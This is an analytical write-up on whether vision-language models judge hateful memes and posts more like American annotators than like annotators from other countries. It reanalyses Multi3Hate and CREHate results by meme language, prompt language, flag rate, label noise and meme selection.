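The large models scored higher than the small ones on every country's labels, but the improvement was five times as large for American labels as for Indian ones. As a result, the average gap between scores on American and Indian labels was 4.0 points for the small models and 8.5 for the large ones. On average, the small models scored highest on American labels by a narrow margin, but two of the three, Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2 8B, scored highest on Mexican labels.

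A small gap does not show that a model is neutral, however, because a model that guessed at random would match each country's label on half of the disputed memes and have no gap. Accuracy on the memes that Americans and Indians label alike gives a rough idea of how much the models guessed. The averages imply that the small models were right on about 65% of these memes and the large models on about 70%, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

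If the small models differed from the large ones only in making more random errors, their gap would be smaller in proportion to their margin over 50%. That margin is 15 points for the small models and 20 for the large ones, so the small models' gap would be three-quarters of the large models' 8.5 points, or about 6.4. It was actually 4.0. More random errors therefore account for roughly half of the difference between the two sizes. The other half may mean that larger models pick up more of what Americans find hateful than of what Indians do, or it may be chance, since there were only three pairs of models and 300 memes.

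### Earlier and later models

Before Multi3Hate, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared text-only models with people from different countries. In the study, 484 volunteers judged 300 text posts, and the researchers correlated the average verdicts from each group of countries with the output of several systems. Rewire, a commercial hate-speech detector, matched people from English-speaking countries better (a correlation of 0.58) than those from any other group. GPT-4's correlation was 0.41 with people from English-speaking countries and 0.17 with Latin Americans, but 0.52 with people from a group of countries that the researchers call Confucian. People from English-speaking countries supplied 4,025 judgements, while Latin Americans supplied only 65. Averages of a few votes are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation, so the English-speaking group had an advantage unrelated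 to the systems' standards.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Multi3Hate's country comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *MemeLens* (Shahroor, Kmainasi et al., 2026), which combined 38 meme datasets, including Multi3Hate, and tested newer models zero-shot. GPT-4.1 reached 61.2% accuracy and Qwen3-VL-8B 55.1%. These are averages over all the datasets, which also cover tasks such as detecting sarcasm and propaganda, so they don't show which country's labels the models matched best.

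Other recent studies compare newer models with local annotators but lack competing labels from a second country:

- *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tests models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on memes from six language communities.
- *AHA-Memes* (2026) covers five model families and about 5,000 Arabic memes.
- *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares a Gemini model's verdicts on videos with those of native speakers in France, Italy and Sweden.

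Studies with only local labels can measure how well a model matches local opinion, but not whether it agrees more with US annotators, because that comparison requires US and local labels for the same items.

The 2024 figures are a poor guide to what a repeat would find. Newer models may read captions better and know more about other countries, which could raise their accuracy against Indian labels. But the large models of 2024 were also better than the small ones, and they had wider US gaps. Testing this would take little work, since the memes and labels already exist. The English image-only experiment uses six prompts for each of 300 memes, so it needs 1,800 answers per model.

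## Does the language of the meme or the prompt change whom the model agrees with?

The language of the meme changes the size of the US gap but rarely changes which country's labels the models agree with most. With English prompts and no typed caption, accuracy was highest against American labels in 19 of the 25 combinations of model and meme language. The gap for India is smaller on memes in languages other than English, especially Hindi, but much of that decrease would be expected if the models simply made more mistakes. The language of the prompt made little difference to whom the models agreed with.

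### The same memes in five languages

When Bui and colleagues gave GPT-4o English prompts and the image alone, its accuracy against American labels exceeded its accuracy against the other countries' labels by this many points:

| Meme language | Germany | Mexico | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.6 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| German | 2.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
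| Mandarin | 5.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Hindi | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

GPT-4o scored 12.7 points higher against American labels than against Indian labels on English memes, but only 4.3 points higher on Hindi memes (69.7% versus 65.4%). On its own, this looks as if Hindi text led the model to judge more as Indians do.

The other columns make that less likely. All four gaps are smallest on Hindi memes, even China's when compared with Mandarin memes and Mexico's when compared with Spanish ones. India's gap on Hindi memes is still the largest of the four. If Hindi captions brought GPT-4o closer to Indian annotators, they also brought it closer to the other three groups.

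### Would more mistakes produce the same result?

Suppose GPT-4o can't make sense of some Hindi captions and guesses on a share r of the memes. A guess matches any country's label half the time, so an accuracy of a% becomes

a′ = (1 − r)·a + r·50,

which is the same as

a′ − 50 = (1 − r)·(a − 50).

Random errors therefore pull every accuracy towards 50% by the same factor, and shrink the gaps between countries by that factor too. Against American labels, GPT-4o's margin over 50% fell from 25.8 points on English memes to 19.7 on Hindi ones, a factor of 0.76. If the added errors were only random, its margin against Indian labels would have fallen from 13.1 points to 10.0, for an accuracy of 60.0%. The accuracy was actually 65.4%, higher than the 63.1% on English memes, and random errors can't raise an accuracy that is already above 50%.

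Something else also affected accuracy, and it wasn't specific to India, since accuracy against Mexican and Chinese labels also ended about 4 points above the predicted values. One explanation is that GPT-4o flagged more of the Hindi memes. American annotators have the lowest flag rate of the five countries, so a model that becomes stricter will tend to agree less with their labels and more with those from the other four.

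A small change to the formula gives an idea of how much this could explain. Suppose that GPT-4o answers "hate" whenever it can't make sense of a caption, instead of guessing. On those memes it then matches a country's label as often as that country flags memes, so the country's flag rate takes the place of the 50. To produce the fall in accuracy against American labels, this would have to happen on about a quarter of the memes. The table compares both predictions with the real accuracies (the American figure is the starting point of the calculation, so it fits by construction):

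| Labels | English memes | Hindi memes, if guessing | Hindi memes, if answering "hate" | Hindi memes, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 75.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Germany | 72.2 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 68.1 |
| Mexico | 69.2 | 64.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| China | 68.7 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| India | 63.1 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 65.4 |

The second version misses the four other countries' accuracies by 2 points on average, and the first by 3.6. Even the second version's figure for Indian labels is 3 points too low, but so is its figure for Mexican labels, and Hindi captions would not be expected to make GPT-4o judge more like a Mexican. A cultural shift towards India remains possible, but these accuracies are not specific evidence for it.

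The rest of the fall may be due to chance. American and Indian labels differ on 99 memes, and the fall in the gap means that GPT-4o switched from the American to the Indian label on about 13 more of them than it switched the other way. If its answers to the English and Hindi versions of a meme were unrelated, the standard error of the 8.4-point fall would be about 4.5 points. The answers are surely related, which makes the error smaller. If 30 of the 99 answers changed, it would be 3.7 points, and the fall would be 2.3 standard errors from zero. Random guessing leaves only 5.4 points unexplained, with a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so this part could easily be noise. GPT-4o also had the largest fall of the five models, and the largest of several results tends to overstate the real effect.

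The other models don't consistently repeat GPT-4o's pattern. On Hindi memes, Qwen2-VL scored 55.8% against Indian labels, close to the 55.5% expected from random guessing. Gemini scored 3.8 points above its expected value and LLaVA OneVision 3.2 points below. By contrast, all four of these models scored above their expected values against Mexican labels, by 2.4 to 4.0 points.

InternVL2 needs a different calculation because its accuracy on Hindi memes ranges from 40.9% to 48.4%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because it gave many nonsensical replies, which count as wrong. If about a fifth of its replies had been unusable and the rest as accurate as on English memes, it would have scored 43.3% against Indian labels, close to its actual score of 43.2%.

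Averaged over all five models, random errors predict the Hindi result almost exactly:

| Meme language | Average accuracy against US labels | Average gap for India | Gap predicted from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.9% | 8.8 | – |
| Spanish | 66.9% | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| German | 66.0% | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Mandarin | 61.6% | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The gap for India was smaller in languages where the models were less accurate, including German and Spanish, which have nothing to do with India. The five-model average hides differences between models, such as GPT-4o's large fall and LLaVA OneVision's small one. Even so, the smaller gap on Hindi memes mostly reflects lower accuracy rather than fairer treatment of Indian users.

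### Typing the caption into the prompt

If the models make more mistakes outside English, they may be failing to read the caption in the picture. If so, the typed captions that Bui and colleagues added in half of their runs should have raised accuracy most in the languages the models read worst.

The typed caption raised four models' average accuracy, measured against American labels, by 0.3 points on English memes, 2.2 on Spanish, 3.1 on German, 4.2 on Mandarin and about 5 on Hindi. (Gemini is left out because its English figures for the two formats are identical.) Accuracy rose most on memes in the two languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. LLaVA OneVision's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 64.1% on Hindi memes and from 55.7% to 65.3% on Mandarin ones. The paper's text gives 64.5% for the Hindi result, but its table lists that as Qwen2-VL's score.

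Typed text may also help because models reason more about it. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) examines why models do worse when a question arrives as an image instead of text, a difference researchers have found in maths, coding and knowledge tasks. It attributes most of the difference to models reasoning less about text in images, and little of it to errors in perception. Training a model on its own reasoning about typed questions, paired with images of the same questions, made it at least as accurate on images as on typed text.

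That can't be the whole explanation here, because English captions in images should then have caused the same trouble as Hindi ones, yet typing out the English captions made almost no difference on average. Legibility also matters, since *VISTA-Bench* (2026) finds that large or standard lettering nearly removes the difference between typed and pictured text. The difference is also smaller when a question comes with a picture (10.5 points on average over 18 models) than when it doesn't (15.2 points), presumably because the picture helps the model work out unclear words. A meme's picture may help less, because the joke often depends on the words not fitting it.

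GPT-4o also had trouble reading Hindi when tested directly. *IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models transcribe scanned book pages in ten Indian languages. On the Hindi pages, GPT-4o's word-level error was 54.6 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst), compared with 16.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those pages average more than 300 words and some are handwritten, so a short meme caption should be much easier to read.

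Newer models would probably have less difficulty reading Hindi captions. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Singh (2026) tested ten systems on the script used for Hindi. On clean computer-set sentences, all ten scored between 91 and 98 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text, with GPT-5.5 at 96.5. On 300 scans of old printed Sanskrit, GPT-5.5 fell to 58.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.3. Meme captions are closer to the clean sentences, although they are laid over a picture. Repeating Multi3Hate with current models would therefore test culture better than the original did.

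Even with typed captions, the models seem to have had trouble understanding Hindi memes. GPT-4o scored 71.3% against American labels on Hindi memes, still 4.2 points lower than on English ones, and Qwen2-VL's gap was still 6.3 points. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) finds the same weakness with Punjabi, which people write in several scripts. On text alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was 74.1% in the Gurmukhi script and 62.4% in Roman letters. Adding images raised accuracy in every script but didn't remove the difference. Poor comprehension may not fully explain the lower accuracy in Multi3Hate, because the Americans judged the English wording, not the translations.

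The results with typed captions also count against the idea that Hindi text brings out Indian norms. With the Hindi words typed out, GPT-4o's accuracy against Indian labels fell from 65.4% to 63.9%, and the gap grew from 4.3 points to 7.4. The gap on Hindi memes also grew for Gemini, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, and shrank only for LLaVA OneVision. These differences amount to a few memes per model, but they suggest that the image-only gaps were small partly because the models misread the text.

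The gap is still smaller on Hindi memes when the models are given typed captions. Averaged over the five models, it is 5.7 points, compared with 10.2 on English memes. Random errors alone would give a gap of 7.4 points there. The remaining 1.7-point difference could come from a slight shift towards Indian judgements, a higher flag rate or chance.

A typed caption sometimes changed more than how well a model read the meme. On Spanish memes, it raised LLaVA OneVision's accuracy against American labels by 1.9 points and lowered its accuracy against the other four countries' labels by 3.7 to 6.4 points, so the model agreed most with American labels instead of Mexican ones. Better reading shouldn't lower a model's accuracy against four of the five countries' labels, but flagging fewer memes might, since it would move the model towards the least strict country. American labels did not come first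 in eight combinations, six of which were image-only, and all three of LLaVA OneVision's exceptions disappeared once it had the typed caption.

### Asking in the local language

An English prompt might lead a model to apply American standards. Bui and colleagues therefore paired the German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin memes, with typed captions, with instructions in the same language as the meme. They did this for GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B, the best closed and best downloadable models in their study.

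Prompting in a country's native language barely changed the models' accuracy against that country's labels in most cases. For GPT-4o, accuracy changed by +0.3 points for Germany, −0.2 for Mexico, +1.0 for India and +0.7 for China. For Qwen2-VL, the changes were −0.7, −0.8, +5.1 and +1.7, in the same order. None of these changes was significant in the researchers' test. Even the 5.1-point gain was not significant, because Qwen2-VL's accuracy varied a lot with the wording of the prompt. Accuracy was still highest against the American labels in all eight cases.

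A test of whether a prompt altered a model's cultural leaning has to compare changes in accuracy across the countries' columns in the results table, because a prompt that helps the model understand its task will raise its accuracy against every country's labels. If the prompt makes the model judge more as Indians do, its accuracy against Indian labels should rise relative to its accuracy against American, German, Mexican and Chinese labels.

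Hindi prompts raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy against all five countries' labels, so its 5.1-point gain on Indian labels doesn't show that native-language prompting brought it closer to Indian judgements in particular. The gain was larger against Mexican (5.3 points), German (6.1) and Chinese (6.5) labels, and smaller only against American ones (3.7).

Better comprehension alone doesn't explain these figures either. It would reduce random errors, which should raise the highest accuracies most, so accuracy against American labels should have gained more than the others. Accuracy exceeded what the random-error calculation predicts from the American gain by 2.3 points for Mexico, 3.5 for India, 3.9 for Germany and 5.3 for China. The excess was smallest for Mexico, which has the lowest flag rate of these four countries, and largest for China, which has the highest, so Qwen2-VL probably flagged more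 memes when instructed in Hindi. The Hindi prompts also replaced the answer letters "a" and "b" with Hindi ones, so the language of the instructions wasn't quite the only change.

Prompting GPT-4o in Hindi did not appear to shift its judgements towards Indian ones. Its accuracy rose by 2.9 points when measured against Mexican labels, 1.9 against German, 1.5 against American and only 1.0 against Indian. All of these gains except the Indian one were significant in the researchers' test.

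The US gap for the matching country, in percentage points, sums up the comparison with the American column:

| Meme language and country | GPT-4o, English prompt | GPT-4o, native prompt | Qwen2-VL, English prompt | Qwen2-VL, native prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Spanish, Mexico | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Hindi, India | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Mandarin, China | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

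Native-language prompts narrowed the gap in four cases and widened it in four, with an average change of 0.2 points. Only Mandarin prompts narrowed it for both models, by about 1.2 points each, or fewer than four memes out of 300. An effect of a point or two could go unnoticed in a dataset this small, but one large enough to cancel the US gap for India would have been visible.

Studies of text-only models disagree about how much the prompt's language matters. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compares models' answers with American and Chinese answers, and found that GPT-4.1 aligned strongly with the Chinese answers when prompted in Chinese. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with a survey of how people judge everyday behaviour. Using local-language prompts for 16 societies slightly improved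 the estimates' correlation with the survey (by 0.04 to 0.12), but every model still underestimated how much the societies differed.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found the opposite effect. It tested 26 models in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and nearly all of them, including those built for Arabic, matched local values less well in these languages than in English. The researchers say that they cannot separate weaker cultural understanding from weaker command of the language, and the same problem arises with the Hindi memes. Native-language prompts also gave mixed results on locally made memes in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, which cites work by Ananthram and colleagues showing that language can affect cultural bias in image understanding.

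Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A survey question about values doesn't specify whose values the answer should reflect, and the language of the question is one of the few clues. Bui and colleagues gave their models a fixed definition of hate speech, which leaves less room for the prompt's language to affect the answer. Language is also an imprecise clue to a country. A Spanish prompt could as easily come from Spain or Argentina as from Mexico, and these prompts didn't indicate that Mexicans would judge the answer.

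## Could the labels or the choice of memes explain the higher agreement with US annotators?

The labels and the choice of memes could explain part of the higher agreement. Three of the five large models in Multi3Hate may have agreed most with Americans because the models flagged few memes and American annotators flagged the fewest. Flagging few memes can't fully explain why GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL agreed more with the American labels than with the Indian ones. The American labels are also slightly more reliable than the others, which adds a point or two to the models' agreement with them. The choice of memes probably raised agreement with the American labels too, but Multi3Hate offers no way to measure by how much.

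### Flagging few memes

By majority vote, American annotators flagged 51% of the memes as hate and Chinese annotators flagged 63%. A program that always answered "not hate" would therefore match 49% of the American labels, 45% of the Mexican, 41% of the German, 40% of the Indian and 37% of the Chinese. Its agreement would be 12 points higher with American than with Chinese annotators, even though it used no information from the memes.

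A model that does look at the pictures can have a milder form of the same advantage. Suppose it catches 50% of hateful memes and clears 95% of harmless ones, whichever country's labels define the two groups. Its accuracies against American and Chinese labels are

0.51 × 50 + 0.49 × 95 = 72.1%

0.63 × 50 + 0.37 × 95 = 66.7%.

The model is equally good at recognising what each public finds hateful, yet it has a US gap of 5.4 points. Most of its mistakes are missed hate, and by Chinese labels there is more hate to miss. In general, if t is the share of hateful memes that a model catches, c the share of harmless memes that it clears, and f a country's flag rate, then

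US gap = (f of the other country − f of the US) × (c − t).

A model that catches 70% of harmful memes and clears 80% of harmless ones would agree with the American labels 74.9% of the time and the Chinese labels 73.7% of the time, a gap of only 1.2 points. A model that catches a larger share of harmful memes than it clears of harmless ones would agree more with the Chinese annotators.

This calculation is slightly idealised. A model gives one set of answers and so has one flag rate, but catching 50% and clearing 95% means flagging 28% of the memes if the American labels are used and 33% if the Chinese ones are. Both can't be true of the same 300 memes. Looking only at the disputed memes avoids the problem. Suppose a model has the same probability p of flagging any disputed meme, whichever of the two publics found it hateful. Its expected gap is then

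US gap = (f of the other country − f of the US) × (1 − 2p).

The gap is largest when p is zero, that is, when the model flags none of the disputed memes. It then equals the difference in flag rates. This gives a ceiling for each country, which can be compared with the real gaps on English memes in the image-only format:

| Country compared with the US | Ceiling from flag rates | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA OneVision | InternVL2 |
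|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 4 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 8 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| India | 9 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| China | 12 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

Gemini, LLaVA OneVision and InternVL2 stay below the ceiling everywhere. InternVL2 fits the explanation particularly well. If it flagged about 18% of the disputed memes, its expected gaps would be 2.6 points for Mexico, 5.1 for Germany, 5.8 for India and 7.7 for China, all within a point of the actual gaps. The accuracies of both InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL also fall steadily from the least strict country to the strictest, which fits the explanation too.

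For India, GPT-4o's gap is well above the ceiling. Of the 99 disputed memes, Indian majorities alone found about 63 hateful, and American majorities alone found about 36 hateful. If GPT-4o had flagged none of them, it would have matched the American label on 63. It actually matched on about 68.5, so it must have flagged at least five or six more of the 36 memes that only Americans found hateful than of the 63 that only Indians did. If it flagged 10 of the 63, for example, it flagged 15 or 16 of the 36, or 43% compared with 16%.

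Chance could produce some of this difference. A p of about 15% comes closest to the real result, with an expected 59 matches with the American label and a standard deviation of 3.6. GPT-4o's 68.5 matches are 2.7 standard deviations above that, and further above the expected number for any other p. The same calculation gives 2.6 for Qwen2-VL. Because the published percentages are rounded, GPT-4o's figure could be from about 2.3 to 3, and the shared templates make both results somewhat less certain. This is still fairly good evidence that these two models distinguished between what Americans and Indians find hateful, and didn't merely flag few memes.

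The evidence for Germany is weaker. Qwen2-VL's 9.2-point gap was the clearest sign that any model agreed more with Americans than with Germans. But if Qwen2-VL had flagged only 7% of the disputed memes, regardless of who found them hateful, its gap would have been within 1.7 standard deviations of the observed one. GPT-4o's 3.6-point gap can be explained without any preference for American judgements, since flagging 28% of the disputed memes in the same way would produce it.

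### Which figures would settle the question

Multi3Hate's published accuracies are not enough to work out how many memes GPT-4o flagged. The share of memes a model flags can't differ from the share a country's annotators labelled hateful by more than the model's error rate against those labels. Applying this limit to all five countries puts GPT-4o's flag rate between 32% and 75%, so GPT-4o may have been much more lenient or much stricter than the American annotators.

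*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* reports the two kinds of error separately, and they differ widely between models. On Arabic memes, with English instructions and no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless memes and missed 50% of the hateful ones, almost the same rates as the lenient model in the example above. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 22% and missed 14%. If these error rates held for every country's labels in Multi3Hate, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement would be 5.5 points higher with US annotators than with Chinese annotators, and GPT-4o-mini's would be 1 point lower.

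A model's strictness can also change with the prompt. When the researchers wrote the instructions in Arabic, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 57% of the harmless memes instead of 22%. Adding one example of each label to the Arabic prompt reduced this to 10%. By the same formula, its apparent preference would change from Chinese labels to American ones, although the example memes had nothing to do with either country. Because only local labels are available, the figures show how much strictness varies but not whose judgements the models matched.

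The most useful addition to Multi3Hate would be each model's false positive and false negative rates against each country's labels. To compare the US with another country, it would be enough to report the share of memes the model flagged among those that only US annotators found hateful, and the same share for those that only the other country's annotators found hateful. If the two shares are equal, the higher agreement with US annotators comes from strictness alone.

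Researchers could also compare the countries at matched flag rates. They would use the probability a model assigns to "hate" rather than its answer, and move the cut-off until the model flags 51% of the memes for the comparison with American labels and 60% for the comparison with Indian ones. Leniency could not explain any remaining gap. Matching the flag rates slightly favours India, the stricter country, because two random sets of verdicts agree 52% of the time if both flag 60% of the memes, and 50% of the time if both flag 51%. Higher agreement with the American labels would therefore be even more convincing.

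A low flag rate may itself have a cultural origin. If a developer trained a model to tolerate offensive jokes because Americans tend to tolerate them, its leniency reflects an American norm, but not if it flags little because it doesn't get the jokes. Users in China would see the same hateful memes go unflagged in both cases. Whatever the cause, a lower cut-off for flagging would bring a merely lenient model closer to the German, Indian and Chinese labels all at once, but it would not stop a model from flagging memes that only Americans find hateful.

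### Noise in the labels

A model can also score lower against one country's labels because those labels are less reliable. Under the beta-distribution estimate used earlier for two panels from one country, a model that always gave the answer most Americans would give would match about 89% of the American labels, while the equivalent figure for Mexico is about 86%.

The US and Mexico have the most and the least reliable labels in Multi3Hate. For a model with GPT-4o's accuracy, that difference in reliability would account for only about 1.5 points of the 6.6-point gap between its agreement with US annotators and with Mexican annotators. The reliability of India's labels, measured by alpha, lies between the two, so reliability can explain no more than about 1.5 points of the 12.7-point gap between the US and India.

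Noise in the labels doesn't explain the ranking of the countries either. Mexican labels were the least reliable, so if noise decided the order, accuracy would be lowest against them. But all five models scored higher against Mexican labels than against Indian or Chinese ones, and for three of the models Mexico ranked second. Mexico's flag rate, the second lowest of the five countries, predicts its place much better than its low reliability does.

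### CREHate, the text-only forerunner

CREHate allows a more direct test of label noise. Lee and colleagues built this dataset of 1,580 English posts before Multi3Hate existed, and collected labels from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and Singapore. They took 980 posts from SBIC, a collection whose posts come from Reddit, Twitter and two far-right sites and mostly reflect North America. They gathered the other 600 themselves, 150 from each country except the United States.

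To find the local posts, the researchers asked people in each country which groups attract hate there and which words express it. They searched local Reddit forums and the comments under local news channels' YouTube videos. Two local annotators judged 300 comments per country, and the researchers kept 50 that neither had called hateful, 50 that only one had and 50 that both had. Even the local annotators therefore disagreed on a third of the posts kept.

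For the final labels, annotators were told to answer from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see the post. This may have made the labels differ more between countries than the annotators' private opinions did.

Agreement between countries ranged from 74.0%, for Singapore and South Africa, to 83.7%, for Australia and the United Kingdom. It tended to be lower between countries that are further apart on an index of cultural norms (a correlation of −0.66), though this is based on only ten pairs drawn from five countries. Two of the researchers examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common single reason.

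Lee and colleagues tested five language models from 2022 and 2023 zero-shot, with ten versions of the prompt each. The models matched each country's labels on the following percentages of posts:

| Model | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Orca 2 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
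| Flan-T5 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| OPT | 69.3 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 64.1 |

GPT-4 agreed most with the Americans and least with the Singaporeans, and naming a country in the prompt hardly changed its accuracies. Its accuracy was 6 points higher with the American labels than with the Singaporean ones, a difference of about 95 posts. No two countries disagreed on more than 26% of the posts (411), so by the sign test the difference is at least 4.7 standard deviations from zero. This is stronger statistical evidence than any single result in Multi3Hate, because this dataset is five times as large.

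Even in this comparison, where everyone reads English, not every language model agrees more with US annotators. OPT repeated the pattern, agreeing most with Americans and least with Singaporeans. But GPT-3.5 agreed more with Singaporeans than with Americans, and Flan-T5 agreed least with Americans, though its five accuracies lie within about a point of one another.

### Posts on which a country's annotators were unanimous

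GPT-4's accuracy was highest against the labels from American annotators, who were the most consistent (an alpha of 0.462), and lowest against those from Singaporeans, who were the least consistent (0.344). Label noise therefore looks like a plausible explanation of GPT-4's result at first.

To check this, Lee and colleagues recalculated each country's accuracy using only the posts on which all five of its annotators agreed. Random errors rarely produce a unanimous wrong label. If every annotator independently chose the wrong option 20% of the time, all five would do so on about 3 posts in 10,000. If such errors had caused GPT-4's gap, it should have nearly disappeared on these posts.

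The gap instead grew to 8.1 points (before rounding), with GPT-4 matching 95.3% of the unanimous American labels and 87.1% of the unanimous Singaporean ones. It therefore disagreed with the Singaporean labels almost three times as often as with the American ones. The South African results support the same conclusion as the Mexican results in Multi3Hate. South Africa's annotators were hardly more consistent than Singapore's (an alpha of 0.351), yet GPT-4 matched 92.8% of their unanimous labels.

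The test rules out narrow votes as the main reason for GPT-4's lower agreement with Singaporeans, but not errors shared by a whole panel. Lee and colleagues recruited Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, restricting the task to experienced workers with "Masters" status, and Singaporeans on another platform, Tictag. If people on one platform understood the definition of hate speech differently, they could be unanimous and still not represent their country. Age could also matter, since 62% of the Singaporean annotators were under thirty, compared with 3% of the Americans. But 74% of the South African annotators were under thirty, so youth alone doesn't explain why agreement was lowest with Singaporeans.

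The unanimous posts also differ between countries. If Singaporeans unanimously call a post hateful but Americans split three to two, the post counts towards the Singaporean accuracy and not the American one. The two accuracies are therefore measured on overlapping sets of posts, and one set may be harder to classify. A cleaner comparison would use only posts on which each panel is unanimous but the two panels disagree. There would be few of these posts, but noise would have almost no effect.

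Strictness also remains a possible explanation. Like Bui and colleagues, Lee and colleagues compared the countries by accuracy, which doesn't show whether GPT-4 missed posts Singaporeans find hateful or flagged posts they find harmless.

### The choice of memes

Neither explanation so far accounts for how Bui and colleagues selected the memes, but they made three choices that could have favoured the American labels.

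The captions came from an English-language site. Americans are more likely than Indians to recognise the references, and the large amounts of English text used to train models may include the same jokes and English-speaking readers' reactions to them. Annotators who don't recognise a reference must judge the literal words or guess, and a model that has learned the reference will then label the meme differently. This would lower accuracy against Indian labels even if Indian and American annotators had the same norms.

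CREHate's annotators could answer "I don't know", and their use of that option shows how much familiarity matters. Australians chose it in 4.8% of their votes on Australian posts and 14.0% on South African ones, and British annotators chose it in 5.0% of their votes on British posts and 12.5% on South African ones, even though all the posts were in English. Lee and colleagues collected further votes until every post had five usable ones, so this uncertainty doesn't appear in the final labels. An annotator in India judging a joke about an American senator may be as unfamiliar with the subject as a Briton reading about a South African party.

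The political topics in Multi3Hate came from issues in US elections. Americans have heard these issues debated for years, and the models' training data includes those debates. People elsewhere may have no settled view of where criticism ends and hate begins on such a topic. With topics from an Indian election, Indian annotators could vote consistently while Americans guessed, and the models could then agree more with the Indian annotators.

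Bui and colleagues also used Llama 3, a language model from the American company Meta, to pre-filter the memes. If Llama 3 classifies hate roughly as Americans do, a meme that is insulting only by Indian standards would be less likely to pass the filter as a hateful example. The remaining hateful memes would be clearer to Americans, which would make the American labels more consistent and easier for similar models to match. But the filter could also have raised agreement with the strict Chinese annotators. If it passed many memes that language models generally classify as hateful, the models tested later would flag many of them too. To find out which effect was larger, annotators from all five countries would have to label the memes that the filter rejected.

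### What happened with locally collected posts

In CREHate, the choice of content can be examined directly, because the same annotators and models judged both the American-leaning posts from SBIC and the local ones. The table shows how far each model's accuracy against American labels exceeded its accuracy against Singaporean labels, in percentage points:

| Model | SBIC posts | Local posts |
|---|---|---|
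| GPT-4 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Orca 2 | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.5 | −5.8 |
| OPT | 5.7 | 4.4 |

For all five models, the comparison is less favourable to American labels on the local posts than on the SBIC posts, by 3.7 points on average. Four of the five models agreed most with American annotators on the SBIC posts, but only GPT-4 and OPT did on the local posts. Flan-T5 changed the most, from agreeing most with the Americans to agreeing least with them and most with the Singaporeans.

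The choice of content can therefore affect which country's annotators a model appears to agree with most. It can't fully explain the higher agreement with US annotators, because GPT-4 still agreed most with them on the local posts, none of which came from the United States. GPT-4's training data may also have included the SBIC posts with their original labels, from American and Canadian annotators, because that collection was public before the model existed. Memorised labels would widen the gap on SBIC posts, but not on comments the researchers had newly collected.

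Local content didn't reduce every gap. GPT-4's US gap for South Africa rose from 1.5 points on the SBIC posts to 4.4 on the local ones, and OPT's rose from 1.1 to 4.5. Only a quarter of the local posts come from South Africa, so most of the set was as foreign to South Africans as to Americans. Accuracy on each country's own posts would be more informative, but with 150 posts per country, only a large difference would be detectable.

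Results can depend on the task as well as the content. In *Beyond Fake News Detection* (Gemelli, Di Cristina and colleagues, 2026), Italian and Farsi speakers judged English news for manipulation. *Culturally Adaptive Explainable LLM Assessment for Multilingual Information Disorder* (Kianimoghadam Jouneghani, 2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick agreed more with the Farsi speakers than with the Italian speakers.

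If the choice of memes mattered as much in Multi3Hate as the choice of posts did in CREHate, it would account for 2 to 4 points of GPT-4o's 12.7-point gap for India, and perhaps all of its gap for Germany. This estimate is rough because CREHate compares different countries and has no pictures, and even its American-leaning half covers a wider range of targets than topics drawn from US elections.

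## What happens with content made outside the English-speaking internet?

Vision-language models make many mistakes on memes from outside the English-speaking internet, but it is unclear whether those mistakes follow American judgement. Bui and colleagues couldn't test this because they took their captions from an English-language site. Researchers who use local memes can't test it either, because they have only local labels to compare the models with.

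### Memes in six languages

The largest of these studies, *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, combines six existing datasets:

| Language | Memes | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3,061 | 13% |
| Bengali | 6,852 | 37% |
| English | 5,029 | 36% |
| German | 179 | 58% |
| Italian | 1,000 | 50% |
| Spanish | 2,263 | 17%, plus 21% "inappropriate" |

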